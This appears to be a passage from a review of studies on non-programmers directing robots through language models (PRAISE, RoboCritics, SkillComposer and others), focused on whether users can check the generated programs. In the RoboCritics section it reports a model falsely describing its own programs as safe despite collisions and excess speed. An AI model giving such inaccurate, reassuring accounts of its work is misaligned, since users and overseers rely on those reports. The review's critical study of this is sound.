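Both studies give some evidence that people with little coding experience can follow a program shown as a flowchart or blocks. Most of Cocobo's participants said the flowchart made the steps clear, and most of Sato and colleagues' participants built programs with some independence. But neither paper describes a test of understanding, such as asking people to predict what the robot would do next.

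There is much less evidence about whether people can find faults. People noticed when a block was missing or when Cocobo repeatedly failed to do what they wanted, but these problems make it harder to finish, unlike the early `break` in the patrol program. A person can understand every box in a flowchart and still not ask what happens when an unregistered visitor arrives. This matters less in Robo-Blocks because the interface did not use Misty's sensors. The programs were fixed scripts, so one complete run showed nearly everything the robot would do.

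*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) found a similar gap among people who wrote map-making programs with a language model. They judged correctness mainly by looking at the map, which was not always enough. They had trouble finding errors in the code because they had not written it and did not know its structure. Robo-Blocks users may find errors more easily because they assemble the blocks and at least know why each one is there, but Sato and colleagues did not test this.

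A later study of the Temi robot offers some evidence that an animated map can help people notice mistakes. In *GenComUI*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 20 people program the robot by voice, once with an animated map of the planned route on the robot's screen and once with only a paper map. Half had no programming experience, and three were professional programmers. With the animated map, some participants said they could quickly tell when the robot had misunderstood them. One realised they had left steps out of their request. Another said that with voice alone, they noticed problems only when the robot carried out the task.

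The performance measures don't show the advantage that participants reported. Everyone succeeded with both versions, and neither completion time nor the number of conversation turns differed significantly. But each task ended only when the participant thought the robot had done it correctly, so an unnoticed fault would have counted as a success. The map also showed what the system had understood from the conversation, but the program could still have differed from the map.

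Neither the Cocobo nor the Robo-Blocks study reports a measure of correctness independent of the participants' own judgement. Sato and colleagues collected the final programs but analysed them for the use of hints. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users analysing data, tested whether people without technical training can detect flaws at all. A similar test would have been feasible with Cocobo, because its task descriptions contain requirements that a researcher could check, such as visiting four places and handling unknown visitors. In Robo-Blocks, each participant programmed a different story, so a researcher would have had to compare each program with that participant's storyboard and goals.

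## Pharmacy staff set up a robot to prepare medicines

*Preparation of Personalized Medicines through Collaborative Robots* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2025) describes PRAISE, a web application developed at the University of Brescia. The language model only fills in a short structured description of a task, whereas in Alchemist and Cocobo GPT-4 writes the whole program. The user checks the description in a graphical form, and conventional software turns it into robot commands. The researchers saw the need to verify Python code as a weakness of Alchemist and wanted to spare pharmacists from it.

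PRAISE is for preparing galenic formulations, medicines that a pharmacist makes for an individual patient, for example to leave out an ingredient the patient is allergic to. Gargioni's doctoral thesis, *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, divides the work into nine steps, based on interviews with three people from the field. The robot would take over three of these steps: mixing the ingredients, filling the capsules (which the system calls packaging) and moving the filled capsules into a bottle or tin (storage). People would still design the formula, weigh the ingredients and check the quality.

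### Filling in a form instead of writing code

Before describing a preparation, the user saves the items it will need. A mixing action has a duration, a speed, a movement pattern, a tool and a height. The user records the height by moving the robot's arm into position by hand. A grid, the plate that holds the empty capsule halves, has a number of rows and columns and a photo from the robot's camera. A container has a position or a photo. Users can give each item extra names to use in the chat and share items with colleagues.

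The user then tells the chat which items to use. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives a list of the entries to fill in and their possible values, and returns the completed description in JSON, a text format for structured data. Without its identification numbers, the example that Gargioni and colleagues publish comes down to this:

```
mixing:     action = shaking, tool = P, time = 10, pattern = C, speed = 2
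packaging:  grid = medium_grid, rows = 6, columns = 6
storage:    container = tin
```

Ordinary software displays the same data as three blocks, one for each step. In these blocks, the user can choose another item from a list or change settings such as the mixing time. Once the user confirms the preparation, a program template supplies the individual robot commands, such as moving to a position.

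These blocks show the same data that the template will use, whereas Cocobo's flowchart could differ from the code. The chat also provides a summary, but the model writes it, so the blocks are the better place to check.

This design limits flexibility. The description can hold only one mixing action, one grid and one container, so a recipe that needs two different rounds of mixing would not fit into a single preparation. Users can add new actions, grids and containers, but a developer would have to change the template to allow a different sequence of steps.

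### Errors that the form prevents and errors that it accepts

Many of the errors that Chen and Huang described can't occur when the model only fills in a form. It writes no Python, so it can't omit an import or call a command that doesn't exist. It also can't drop a minus sign from a coordinate, as in the invented cup program, because it only names the container, and the position is one the user recorded.

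The remaining errors are entries that the form allows but that are wrong for the job. The examples below follow from the system's design; the researchers did not report them.

| Step | Permitted entry | Why it is wrong | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 10 seconds | The recipe needs 100 seconds | By comparing the form with the recipe |
| Mixing | A colleague's shared action | It has a similar name but a higher speed | By opening the action's details |
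| Packaging | Six rows and six columns | The grid on the bench has five of each | By comparing the form with the grid |
| Storage | The usual tin | Someone has moved the tin | Only by looking at the bench |

A wrong grid could change the dose. If a pharmacist weighed out enough of a drug for 25 capsules but the robot divided the mixture equally across a grid for 36, each capsule would contain about 69% of the intended dose. Both grid sizes are legitimate, and the description does not include the amount of drug.

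It does not include the ingredients. Gargioni and colleagues present this as a privacy benefit, because the model never receives the medicine's composition. But it also means the software has no basis for warning that 10 seconds is too short for a particular powder. Only someone who knows the recipe can judge that, so a pharmacist's knowledge should help more here than a programmer's.

In the nine-step process, a person may adjust the acidity, filter the product and test its quality after the robot mixes it and before the robot fills the capsules. The published description has no entry for a pause. Gargioni explains in his thesis that the group had not implemented this coordination between person and robot, mainly because of the available equipment's limitations. Without it, even a correctly completed form would not ensure that the robot waited for the quality check.

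### Assumptions about the robot and the workspace

Gargioni and colleagues state what they take for granted about the robot:

- Objects stand in fixed positions in a prepared workspace, and if the setup is correct, the program will not cause collisions.
- If the setup is wrong or a person gets in the way, the robot's built-in collision protection stops it.
- The developers' movement patterns avoid singularities, which are arm positions where control becomes unstable. When users teach a movement by hand, the arm allows only feasible ones.
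- Robotics experts calibrate the robot when they release the system.

These assumptions are reasonable for a prototype, and they spare pharmacy staff checks that few of them could do. But somebody still has to check that every object is in place, and the form doesn't help with this. Collision protection covers only some of the consequences of a missing or misplaced object. If the tin is missing, for example, the arm could drop capsules onto the bench without triggering it.

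### Nine people, five tasks and no moving robot

Five women and four men aged 24 to 45 took part in the user study in September 2023. Gargioni and colleagues describe all nine as pharmacists in their abstract, but their table lists six pharmacists, two doctoral students (in virology and chemistry) and a nurse assistant who worked in a pharmacy. Everyone rated their computer knowledge at 3 or 4 out of 5. Their ratings of their knowledge of galenic preparations ranged from 1 for the nurse assistant to 5 for two of the pharmacists.

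In Gargioni's thesis, one of the three experts interviewed for the design has the same age, sex, job, years of experience and computer rating as the nurse assistant in the study. If they are the same person, she already knew about the project when she took part in the study.

Participants joined by video call for 30 to 40 minutes, including an introduction of about five minutes. They thought aloud while working through five tasks:

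1. Save a mixing action with a duration of 60 seconds, medium speed, a cross-shaped pattern and a spatula.
2. Save a grid with five rows and five columns.
3. Use the chat to create a preparation from these two items and a new container.
4. Check the details in the graphical form, then change the time to 120 seconds, the spatula to a pestle and the grid to six rows and six columns.
5. Create another preparation in the form, without using the chat.

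The study simulated the robot operations. When a participant clicked to record a height or take a photo, the system loaded stored data. This avoided a problem seen in tests of the group's earlier system, CAPIRCI, where people sometimes misunderstood the order in which to move a real arm and photograph an object. Three participants in the PRAISE study were still confused because the screen didn't confirm that the system had recorded the height.

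The fourth task comes closest to a test of checking, since participants had to see whether all the details were correct. But the researchers do not say whether they planted errors, how many of the nine preparations contained any, or what the participants found. The chat may have filled in everything correctly, leaving no errors to find.

The task was also easier than checking a real preparation. The instructions gave most of the values, so a participant could compare them with the form without knowing anything about medicines. In a pharmacy, the user would have to decide what the values should be. In the same task, participants saved the grid as five by five, with a photo, and then changed it to six by six. Gargioni and colleagues mention no warning about a possible mismatch between the numbers and the photo.

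### What participants did when they were unsure

All nine participants completed the tasks, though several needed help. Three did not know how to begin the chat and asked questions such as "What should I tell it?" The developers had put two opening messages on the screen, but participants mistook them for part of the page and ignored them.

At other times the model stopped guiding people, for example by confirming the last step without giving the next one. Three participants asked the researcher, "What should I do now?" The researcher suggested asking the chat, which worked and also produced the summary that the chat should have offered unprompted. If a user wrote only that they were done, the conversation ended there. That person would still see the form but would miss the first chance to check the preparation.

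At first, two participants could not connect what they were doing on the screen with the work in the laboratory. A short explanation was enough for them to continue, but the problem matters for checking because a person who can't picture what the robot will do with a grid can't judge whether a 5 in the form makes sense, even if they can confirm it is there.

The chat worked well despite variation in how people expressed themselves. Six participants used Italian, two changed language partway through, and one began with the storage step. Names caused more difficulty. Three participants called their mixing action "Mixing", which was already the name of the step, and the chat replied that it would use the Mixing action for the Mixing step. The reply made them realise they had given one word two meanings, a mistake one participant compared to giving a person "the name 'Name'". They checked the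 side panel, which showed the preparation so far, and the entries were correct.

This is the clearest example of checking in the study. An odd sentence made people doubt whether the system had understood them, so they looked at the recorded entries. But the entries were correct, so this doesn't show that people would have found an error, or that they would have checked without the odd wording.

A less obvious ambiguity might not produce such a clue. Suppose a user has saved two actions, "gentle mixing" and "fast mixing", and asks for "the usual mixing". The model might choose the wrong one and confirm it in a natural sentence. The form would then show a valid name, so the user would have to remember which action the recipe needed to notice the mistake. Extra names and shared items increase the risk, because a colleague may use the same word for something else. The software could reject names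 that match a step or another item, and the chat could list the possible items when a request fits more than one.

One participant asked, out of curiosity, what a container was made of, and the chat answered "glass". Gargioni and colleagues consider this reply reasonable and a sign of robust language understanding. But a saved container has no entry for its material, so the model was guessing unless the participant had already mentioned glass. The answer did no harm because it did not become part of the preparation. Still, a guess would be hard to reconcile with their claim that their instructions to the model completely avoided nonsensical or wrong answers in this study. They also list rare cases of imprecise output and misinterpreted requests among the limitations.

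### A high score for dependability

Participants completed the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) immediately after the tasks. It has six scales, each scored from −3 to 3, and a published benchmark sorts the scores into five ranges from "bad" to "excellent".

| Scale | Mean score, where reported | Benchmark range |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 2.11 | Excellent |
| Attractiveness | 2.04 | Excellent |
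| Stimulation | | Excellent |
| Efficiency | | Good |
| Novelty | | Good |
| Perspicuity (how easy the system is to understand and learn) | | Above average |

The dependability scale measures how the interaction felt: whether it was predictable, supportive and secure, and whether it met expectations. As with the SUS, a fault that participants overlooked would not lower the score. They also could not base their answers on what the robot did, because no robot carried out their preparations. The result shows that they felt in control during a short session, not that their programs were correct.

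In the interviews, one participant said that she trusted the chat once she had seen it understand her input. However, a few correct replies to simple requests are weak evidence of how it will handle an ambiguous one. Two participants preferred the graphical form, which resembled the worksheet they used for galenic preparations, and one of them found it easier to relate to the real work than the chat. A familiar layout could well help people notice a wrong entry, but the study did not compare error detection in the form and the chat.

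Gargioni and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and fairly young, that the remote sessions limited what they could observe, and that working without a robot may have affected how useful the system seemed. Two participants doubted whether older colleagues would adapt to the system. The researchers recommend testing a newer model, since they used GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was the strongest free model available to them. They still conclude that the study showed their approach is valid. It does show that people who work with medicines can fill in and edit this kind of form with little training, but it did not test the stronger claim that the form lets them easily verify whether a robot task is correct.

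### Earlier and later systems from Brescia

The group combined chat with graphical editing in CAPIRCI, before it used language models. CAPIRCI used conventional language-processing software that could handle only simple commands, such as putting ten flasks in a box. The user could then check and change the program as a set of blocks. In one experiment, which Gargioni summarises in his thesis, 20 people without robot programming experience used either chat and blocks or blocks alone. Those with both completed four laboratory-style tasks faster and had higher success rates. In a second study, ten people worked through eight tasks, ending with a program running on the real robot. All the SUS scores were above 80.

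The thesis also reports that all participants could complete the assigned tasks. The "success rates" in the first study must therefore have measured something stricter than eventual completion, but the summary does not define them. The results support offering a chat alongside blocks, but they are weaker evidence about checking a language model's work, because CAPIRCI's simple parser made different mistakes from a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to almost anything.

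*Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks* (Gargioni and Fogli, 2024) replaced the parser with ChatGPT and the original blocks with Google's Blockly. Programs made with the new prototype have a robot pick up objects and put them somewhere else, with an optional movement in between. In the paper's example, a robot shakes five highlighters and puts them in a box. As in PRAISE, the model fills in a structured description, and ordinary software converts it into blocks.

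Gargioni and Fogli designed a simpler format for the model because ChatGPT could not always produce output that Blockly accepted. A structured description therefore prevents format errors only if the model can fill it in reliably. The prototype's chat also could not create nested instructions, such as a repetition inside a condition. Gargioni and Fogli did not report a user study, but planned one with university students from outside computer science.

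Gargioni's *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins* describes a later version that uses GPT-4o and Blockly. It adds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings, so users can test a program before running it on the real robot. The chat can now handle two levels of nesting, and users can build more complicated programs from blocks. In one scenario, a technician wants the robot to wait until the technician touches it, then shake a test tube and put it in a container.

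The simulation can't sense a real touch, so the user has to specify whether the signal arrives. Only a run without the signal shows whether the robot waits for it. At that stage, Gargioni had not evaluated the system with users.

PRAISE itself has neither Blockly nor the simulation. In his thesis, Gargioni reports that three specialists in human-computer interaction rated its testability as medium for this reason. To see whether users' skills could make up for such gaps, the researchers gave a questionnaire to 12 pharmacists, seven nursing students and a doctor. The group scored high on all five skills it covered, including evaluation. Gargioni concludes that pharmacists' strong evaluation skills adequately compensate for the medium testability.

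The questionnaire doesn't support that conclusion, although pharmacists may be good at checking, since their work demands it. It asked people to rate their own approach to solving problems at work, and the thesis describes no test of whether those with higher ratings found more errors in a preparation. The statistical test also pooled everyone's answers, although answers from the same person are not independent.

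Gargioni's thesis calls the later environment ADMIRABLE and includes a user study of it. The study used observation, interviews, quantitative data, and the SUS and NASA-TLX questionnaires.

A simulation like ADMIRABLE's could help pharmacy staff notice some errors that a form doesn't show, such as an arm moving to the wrong container. It would be less useful for errors in the medicine itself. Unless it also modelled the powder, it wouldn't show whether the ingredients were poorly mixed, which could happen even if the robot made every movement correctly. In *Empowering Users in Human-Robot Interaction through End-User Development and Large Language Models*, Gargioni acknowledges that the digital twin simplifies many aspects of handling real objects, and recommends tests with test tubes and pharmaceutical tools.

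## Novices program an arm with and without automatic motion checks

A form or flowchart can show where a robot arm will put a cup, but not how fast the arm will move on the way or whether it will leave room for someone's fingers. RoboCritics, developed at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, adds automatic checks, called critics, that test the arm's movement. Kim and colleagues gave the critics to only half of their participants, so the study isolates the effect of a single checking aid. The studies of Alchemist, Cocobo and PRAISE made no such comparison.

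Participants used a web page with a chat, a panel of critics and a simulation to program a UR3e, a small robot arm designed to work near people. GPT-4o wrote the programs.

### Five tests of the arm's movement

When the user runs a program, the software calculates the whole movement and records the arm's state at each step: the angle of every joint, the position of every rigid section (link), the distances between links, and the time. Each critic checks this record and returns OK, a warning or an error, with an explanation.

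| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | How fast a point on each link moves | Above the recommended speed | Above the robot's maximum |
| Space usage | The volume enclosing all the positions the links pass through | More than half of the permitted workspace | Beyond the workspace boundary |
| Gripper direction | Whether the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, like a spear | Fast and closely aligned | Faster or more closely aligned |
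| Collision | The distance between the gripper and nearby objects | Too close | Overlapping |
| Pinch points | The gaps between links, where a hand could get trapped | Narrow | Dangerously narrow |

The speed calculation is simple. For each link, the critic compares the position of one point at two successive steps:

```
speed = distance moved / time taken
      = |p(t) − p(t−1)| / (time(t) − time(t−1))
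```

If a point near the gripper moves 6 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, its speed is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2 metres per second. This exceeds the recommended limit of 1 metre per second, so the critic issues a warning. A single such step gives the whole program a warning.

This critic measures how fast parts of the arm move through space, not how fast a joint turns, despite its name. When a joint turns at 3 radians per second, about half a revolution per second, a point 40 centimetres away moves at 1.2 metres per second and a point 10 centimetres away at only 0.3. The same turn may therefore cause a warning when the arm is stretched out and none when it is folded. That is reasonable for protecting people nearby, who would be hit by the moving link, but it is a poor measure of strain on the joint.

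None of the five critics compares the movement with the user's request. In the invented cup program, the joint speed critic would flag the fast swing, but none would flag the missing minus sign. If the user slowed the arm down, the program could get a perfect score and still leave the cup 40 centimetres from the tray. Kim and colleagues suggest adding critics for task logic and goals, and other researchers already check plans against formal rules.

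The critics come from *CoFrame*, a training system for robot operators that Schoen, White and colleagues presented in 2022. They based it on an earlier study of how experts think about robots that share a workspace with people. RoboCritics adapts five of CoFrame's 19 checks. It leaves out, among others, the checks for dangerous objects in the gripper and for movement through the area where a person works, so an arm that slowly carried an uncovered knife past someone could pass all five critics.

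### From a warning to a revised program

Suppose a user has corrected the import and the tray position in the cup program, and only the excess speed remains. The user selects the joint speed critic and presses "Run Code". The terminal then shows a warning that the speed is above the recommended value, with a suggestion to slow the arm during `move_to` commands and a note that the program may take longer.

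If the user presses "Fix", the interface sends this message to GPT-4o. The system also retrieves earlier requests, programs and critic results so that the model can revise the program instead of starting again. The model returns a new version, perhaps with a different number in `reduce_speed`, which appears in the chat. The user doesn't have to read it or run it, but can only find out whether the warning has gone by running it with the critic switched on.

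The published warning gives the type of command but not the particular movement that was too fast. The cup program has five `move_to` commands, and slowing them all could remove the warning but make the robot needlessly slow. CoFrame shows an operator where the problem is by highlighting the movement, plotting each joint's speed over time and colouring the arm's path by speed.

### Rules in the prompt and tests outside the model

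A simpler approach is to describe the critics' rules in the prompt and tell the model to review its own program. Kim and colleagues compared this with external critics on three tasks, without participants. They allowed up to five attempts per task, stopping early if the model marked the program complete and made no further changes. They scored the results on the user study's 0-to-10 program quality scale.

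| Task | Score with rules in the prompt | Score with external critics | Attempts with rules in the prompt | Attempts with external critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

With the rules in the prompt, the model often described a program as safe when it still contained collisions, high speeds or poor gripper angles. In one example, it wrote that it had used `lib.reduce_speed(25)` to enhance safety. The command's input is a time, so the resulting speed presumably also depends on how far the arm has to travel. A reader of the code would have to work out that distance separately, and might well believe the claim without doing so.

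The difference in scores is weaker evidence than the false assurances. It comes from three pairs of programs, one of them tied, and the external critics that gave the feedback also gave the scores. The model also had more than twice as many attempts with external critics. Requiring five revisions under both methods would have separated the effect of the critics' feedback from the effect of trying again.

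Neither method could reliably remove pinch points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts, the small function library and the arm's starting position. In an example from CoFrame, an operator solves the same problem by adding an intermediate position that makes the arm bend differently. CoFrame's positions include the gripper's angle as well as its location, whereas the `move_to` command in RoboCritics takes only a location. The model could add an intermediate position, but it apparently had little control over how the arm bent to reach it.

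### Eighteen people and three tasks

Kim and colleagues recruited nine men and nine women through a university mailing list. Participants had to be adults in the United States who spoke fluent English. They were 19 to 68 years old, with an average age of 39, and were a more varied group than the graduate students who tried Alchemist. The paper does not report their experience with programming or robots, so we don't know how many were novices. With nine people in each group, two or three experienced programmers in one group could have noticeably affected the results.

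After a ten-minute tutorial, participants had ten minutes for each of three tasks, which they did in random order. In the recycling task, the robot had to discard several objects without hitting anything. In the sorting task, it had to separate apples by ripeness for making jam. The breakfast task was the hardest because it combined several goals and required the program to keep track of what had already happened. Both groups could see the code and replay the simulation, but only one had the critics and their "Fix" buttons.

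The table gives the mean score in each group, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | With critics | Without critics | 95% confidence interval for the difference | p | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 (0.97) | 5.56 (1.13) | 0.17 to 2.28 | .026 | 1.16 |
| Sorting | 6.67 (0.87) | 5.44 (1.24) | 0.16 to 2.29 | .027 | 1.15 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 (2.51) | 3.89 (3.02) | −1.10 to 4.44 | .221 | 0.60 |

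In each of the first two tasks, the group with critics scored about 1.2 points higher, roughly as if each person had turned one error into a warning, or one warning into an OK. An effect size above 1 means the group averages were more than a standard deviation apart, which is a large difference. But the confidence intervals are wide, and their lower ends are close to no difference.

The difference in average scores was largest on the breakfast task, but it was not statistically significant because scores varied so much within each group. Kim and colleagues do not say how they scored programs that were unfinished or would not run when the ten minutes ended. A few such programs could explain much of the variation.

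Testing three tasks separately raises the probability that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction, a strict way to allow for this, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests. The paper does not report one, but with three tests the threshold would be about .017. The p-values of .026 and .027 are both above that, so none of the three differences would count as significant after the correction.

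The group with critics scored higher on all three tasks. However, the same 18 people did every task, so if that group had better programmers by chance, its score would have been higher each time. Comparing each person's average across the tasks would have given a single, clearer test.

The groups did not differ significantly on SUS, NASA-TLX or a third questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, learning and satisfaction. Kim and colleagues conclude that the critics improved programs without making the system less usable. With nine people per group, though, the study would probably have detected only a large difference, so the critics may have added some work or frustration that it missed.

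### What a score of 6.78 leaves in a program

Even with critics, participants' programs had problems. The nine recycling programs averaged 6.78 out of 10, or 61 of a possible 90 points, so they lost 29 points in total. A program loses one point for each warning and two for each error, so between 15 and 29 of the 45 critic results were warnings or errors, or roughly two to three per program. Without critics, the group lost 40 points, which means between 20 and 40 warnings or errors.

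These are counts of critics that found a problem. The number of separate faults could be higher, because a program gets one collision result whether the gripper comes too close to one object or to four.

On the other hand, some of the lost points may have been unavoidable. The collision critic compares simple boxes drawn around the gripper and the object, and these boxes would normally overlap when the gripper closes around the object to pick it up. Unless the critic makes an exception for that object, which the paper does not mention, a successful grasp could count as an error. Pinch points may also have been impossible to remove with the available commands. If so, the highest realistic score was below 10, which makes 6.78 a better result than it appears.

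A bigger problem is that the five critics also scored the programs. One group could see the scoring criteria while working and press a button to address each one, so its higher score was to be expected. A slower arm or a wider gap is still a real change in the movement, but the score doesn't measure whether the programs became safer in ways the critics don't check, or whether they did the task any better.

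The paper does not report how many people completed each task. Participants could see the real arm move, but a problem with its gripper kept them from seeing the whole task, so they had to rely mainly on the simulation to tell whether the apples would end up in the right place.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the critics' results with robotics experts' judgements. The critics draw on expert knowledge, but an expert's rule can still have a badly chosen threshold. Schoen and colleagues noted in 2022 that experts had not yet evaluated CoFrame. White (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Collaboration through Abstraction and Scaffolding in Planning and Programming Interfaces*, later had three industry experts try it for 15 minutes each. They liked how it drew attention to safety problems, and one singled out the displays of pinch points and collisions. But White, who worked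 on both systems, collected their opinions through a questionnaire and interviews and did not test how often the checks were right.

A simple independent test would be to have robotics experts watch the simulated movements, without knowing which group produced them, and judge whether the movements were safe and the robot did the assigned task. This would also show how often the critics raise false alarms, which matters when a button automatically changes the program in response to an alarm.

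### How participants used the critics

The interviews reveal more than the scores about how people checked their programs. One participant, P19, accepted automatic fixes without examining them: "I didn't really analyze it or take it in." P19 assumed that a successful fix would make the program work, and planned to press the buttons again if it did not.

This can work as a way to remove warnings if the critics run again after every change, because the user can then check whether the speed has fallen without understanding the new code. But regenerating any program risks changing other parts of its behavior. For example, a fix for a collision could make the arm release a cup from higher up, and none of the critics would flag it.

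P14 hardly used the critics at first because getting the objects into the box seemed more urgent, and treated movement restrictions as fine-tuning for the end. The ten-minute limit may have left little time for this, and a late change can break a task that was working.

White found similar habits among 13 students who tried CoFrame, where people build programs from blocks without a language model. Two preferred to finish building before looking at any feedback. Students had to request the feedback, which led one to assume there was nothing to fix when the panel showed no errors. Another thought people might forget to refresh the panel.

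RoboCritics has the same weakness because users choose which critics to run. Participants concentrated on collisions, joint speed and space usage, but the final score included all five critics. Someone who never ran the pinch-point critic would have seen no warning about pinch points but still lost points for them. A breakdown of the scores by critic would show whether this explains many of the lost points, and would help separate warnings that people ignored from problems the system never showed them.

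Joint speed did not bother P12, who assumed the robot would work behind a protective barrier. That might be a sensible judgement in a fenced-off factory cell, but it would be a poor one for an arm beside a laboratory bench. The critic has no information about the setting, so P12's programs would have lost the same points for speed in either. The system could have users specify where people will stand and set the thresholds accordingly.

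Others found the fixes too cautious. P16 described "being stuck trying not to hit the object" when the obvious solution was to move above it. Some fixes passed a critic's check but made the program worse at the task. P11, P14 and P16 wanted more control over how far a correction went, and often preferred to type specific changes themselves. P11 also learned from the automatic fixes that changing a number in the program could change how the arm moved. The study did not test whether knowing this would help P11 notice a bad number without a critic.

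### Faults that appear only when the program runs

Research on industrial robots provides more evidence that reading the code is not enough. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, had a language model write programs for ABB robots and ran them in the manufacturer's simulation software. The study had no participants. Before each simulation, the system checked that the program was complete and included the requested objects, tools and movements.

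In one task, a suction gripper moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The boxes were 100 millimetres tall, and the program released each one with the tool 40 millimetres above its top. When the system reused this setting for a box twice as tall, the release point was 60 millimetres below the new box's top. The code was valid and the arm could reach every position, but the simulated box did not come off the gripper. Raising the setting from 40 to 140 millimetres solved the problem.

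A careful reader who knew both box heights and what the setting measured could have found this fault by subtraction. An end user who saw only `40` in a list of numbers would have had little reason to try. The simulation revealed the fault without anyone having to suspect that number.

Zhou and colleagues also used a kind of check that RoboCritics lacks. Their system accepted a placement only if the box no longer moved with the gripper and stayed close to its intended position on the pallet. A similar check would catch the cup that lands beside the tray, provided someone had specified where the cup should go. It would not replace the motion critics, because a box can arrive in the right place after a dangerously fast swing.

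A second fault would have been much harder to find by reading. The robot had to build a pyramid of 14 of the taller boxes. The first two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach. On the third, the arm placed six boxes correctly before one of its wrist joints went out of range. This was caused by a combination of the box positions, the arm's design and the joint angles it used over repeated cycles. The successful version returned the wrist to a neutral angle after each cycle before moving the arm to its home position.

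Zhou and colleagues chose the release task because it contained a fault that a program can have even when its syntax is correct. Their case studies therefore show that such faults occur, but not how often. The pyramid still illustrates the risk of short tests, since a user who watched the robot place one box, or even five, would have had every reason to approve the program.

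## Novices correct generated programs and plans over several rounds

A generated program may need several corrections before it does what the user wanted. RoboCritics offers one-click fixes, though some participants in Kim and colleagues' study warned against relying on them too heavily. In SkillComposer, a second language model reviews each program before it runs. SHRIMP lets people change individual steps of a robot's plan. VeriPlan, which makes everyday plans and involves no robot, turns the user's requirements into logical rules and checks each plan against them.

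### A second model reviews the program

Woods and Seifi built SkillComposer for a simulated caregiving robot. It handles each request in four steps:

1. A coder model writes a program as a list of function calls.
2. An evaluator model reads the request and the program. If it judges that the program doesn't do what the user asked, it describes the problem and the coder tries again.
3. Ordinary software checks that every function exists and has the inputs it needs.
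4. The program runs in the simulation. If no version passes within five attempts, the user gets an error message.

Woods and Seifi call this a generate-test loop, but the evaluator only reads the program without running it, so a fault that shows up only in the robot's movement can go undetected.

SkillComposer uses an algorithm called Stitch to find recurring sequences of calls, which it adds to its function library. A language model names each one, for example `hand_object_to_user`. The system doesn't ask the user whether a program worked before learning from it. If the evaluator accepts the same faulty sequence more than once, the fault could become part of a skill, and later programs that use the skill would contain the fault under a harmless-looking name. The study does not report whether this happened.

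Woods and Seifi first tested the system without participants, running each of 40 requests five times. The table shows how often the program fulfilled the request.

| Type of request | Coder alone | With evaluator | With evaluator and learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple handling of objects | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Spatial reasoning | 24% | 76% | 40% |
| Several steps | 32% | 100% | 96% |
| Planning towards a goal | 8% | 68% | 76% |
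| Interaction with a person | 14% | 94% | 86% |
| Several steps of interaction | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The evaluator made a large difference to everything except the simplest requests. But the full system still failed on 60% of the spatial requests, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can. The results don't separate failures where the evaluator accepted a wrong program from those where the loop gave up. The difference matters to users because only the second kind produces an error message.

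### Twelve novices program a feeding robot

The user study had 12 participants aged 23 to 67, nine men and three women, with at most beginner-level experience of programming or robotics. In a 75-minute session, each person used both SkillComposer and the coder model alone. The screen looked the same for both, and the researchers balanced which one came first. After a practice task, participants had to rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed a simulated person. They wrote their own prompts and could send as many as they liked.

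| Task | System | People who succeeded | Mean number of prompts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | Coder alone | 6 of 12 | 5.8 | 6:09 |
| | SkillComposer | 11 of 12 | 1.9 | 3:20 |
| Prepare a meal | Coder alone | 11 of 12 | 8.2 | 6:10 |
| | SkillComposer | 11 of 12 | 3.2 | 3:59 |
| Feed the person | Coder alone | 9 of 12 | 6.6 | 3:48 |
| | SkillComposer | 8 of 12 | 3.5 | 4:16 |

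Over the three tasks, participants sent an average of 8.6 prompts with SkillComposer and 20.6 without it. These counts include first requests and instructions for the next step as well as corrections. With the coder alone, people learned to give one small instruction at a time. One participant said, "I have to break down one task into six or seven prompts". Much of the work SkillComposer saved was therefore probably breaking tasks down, and the study doesn't show how much was correcting mistakes.

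The only clear difference in success was on the first task, when people were still learning how to instruct the coder model. Even there, the evidence is limited, because the same 12 people used both systems and an exact test on their paired results would give a p-value of at least .06. Woods and Seifi also don't explain who judged success or by what criteria.

Feeding often required small adjustments near the end, and the evaluator was a disadvantage for these. In the tests without participants, the evaluator made generating a program four to five times slower. A third of the participants failed to feed the simulated person when using SkillComposer, and the study does not report whether they realised they had failed.

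Eleven of the 12 participants preferred SkillComposer, mostly because they could give it a whole task at once. One said, "It feels like [SkillComposer] understands me". SkillComposer's mean SUS score was 72.1, compared with 61.4 for the coder alone, but none of the differences in ratings, including this one, were statistically significant.

With SkillComposer, participants were mainly left to watch the result, without the pauses for checking that separate instructions allow. The study did not test whether this made people check less carefully.

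### Thirty-five people revise a plan step by step

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder and colleagues (2026) had 35 adults plan kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms. A camera locates the objects, the user types a request, and GPT-5.1 returns a plan made of blocks. One block might move a bowl to the centre of the table, and it opens into smaller blocks for steps such as positioning the arm and closing the gripper.

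The user can run the whole plan in a simulation or step through it block by block. The simulation models physics, so it shows whether a bowl that the arm releases at the edge of a box lands inside or outside. To correct a plan, the user can write a new prompt, add or reorder blocks, or change a setting such as where the arm puts an object down. The system keeps earlier versions so the user can go back to them.

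Software also corrects each generated plan. It moves the gripper closer if it would be too far from an object to grasp it, pulls one arm back if the two would collide, and raises the arm's path if something is in the way. Schroder and colleagues do not say whether these checks run again after a manual edit. If they don't, a person who changes one position could bring back a collision that the software had removed.

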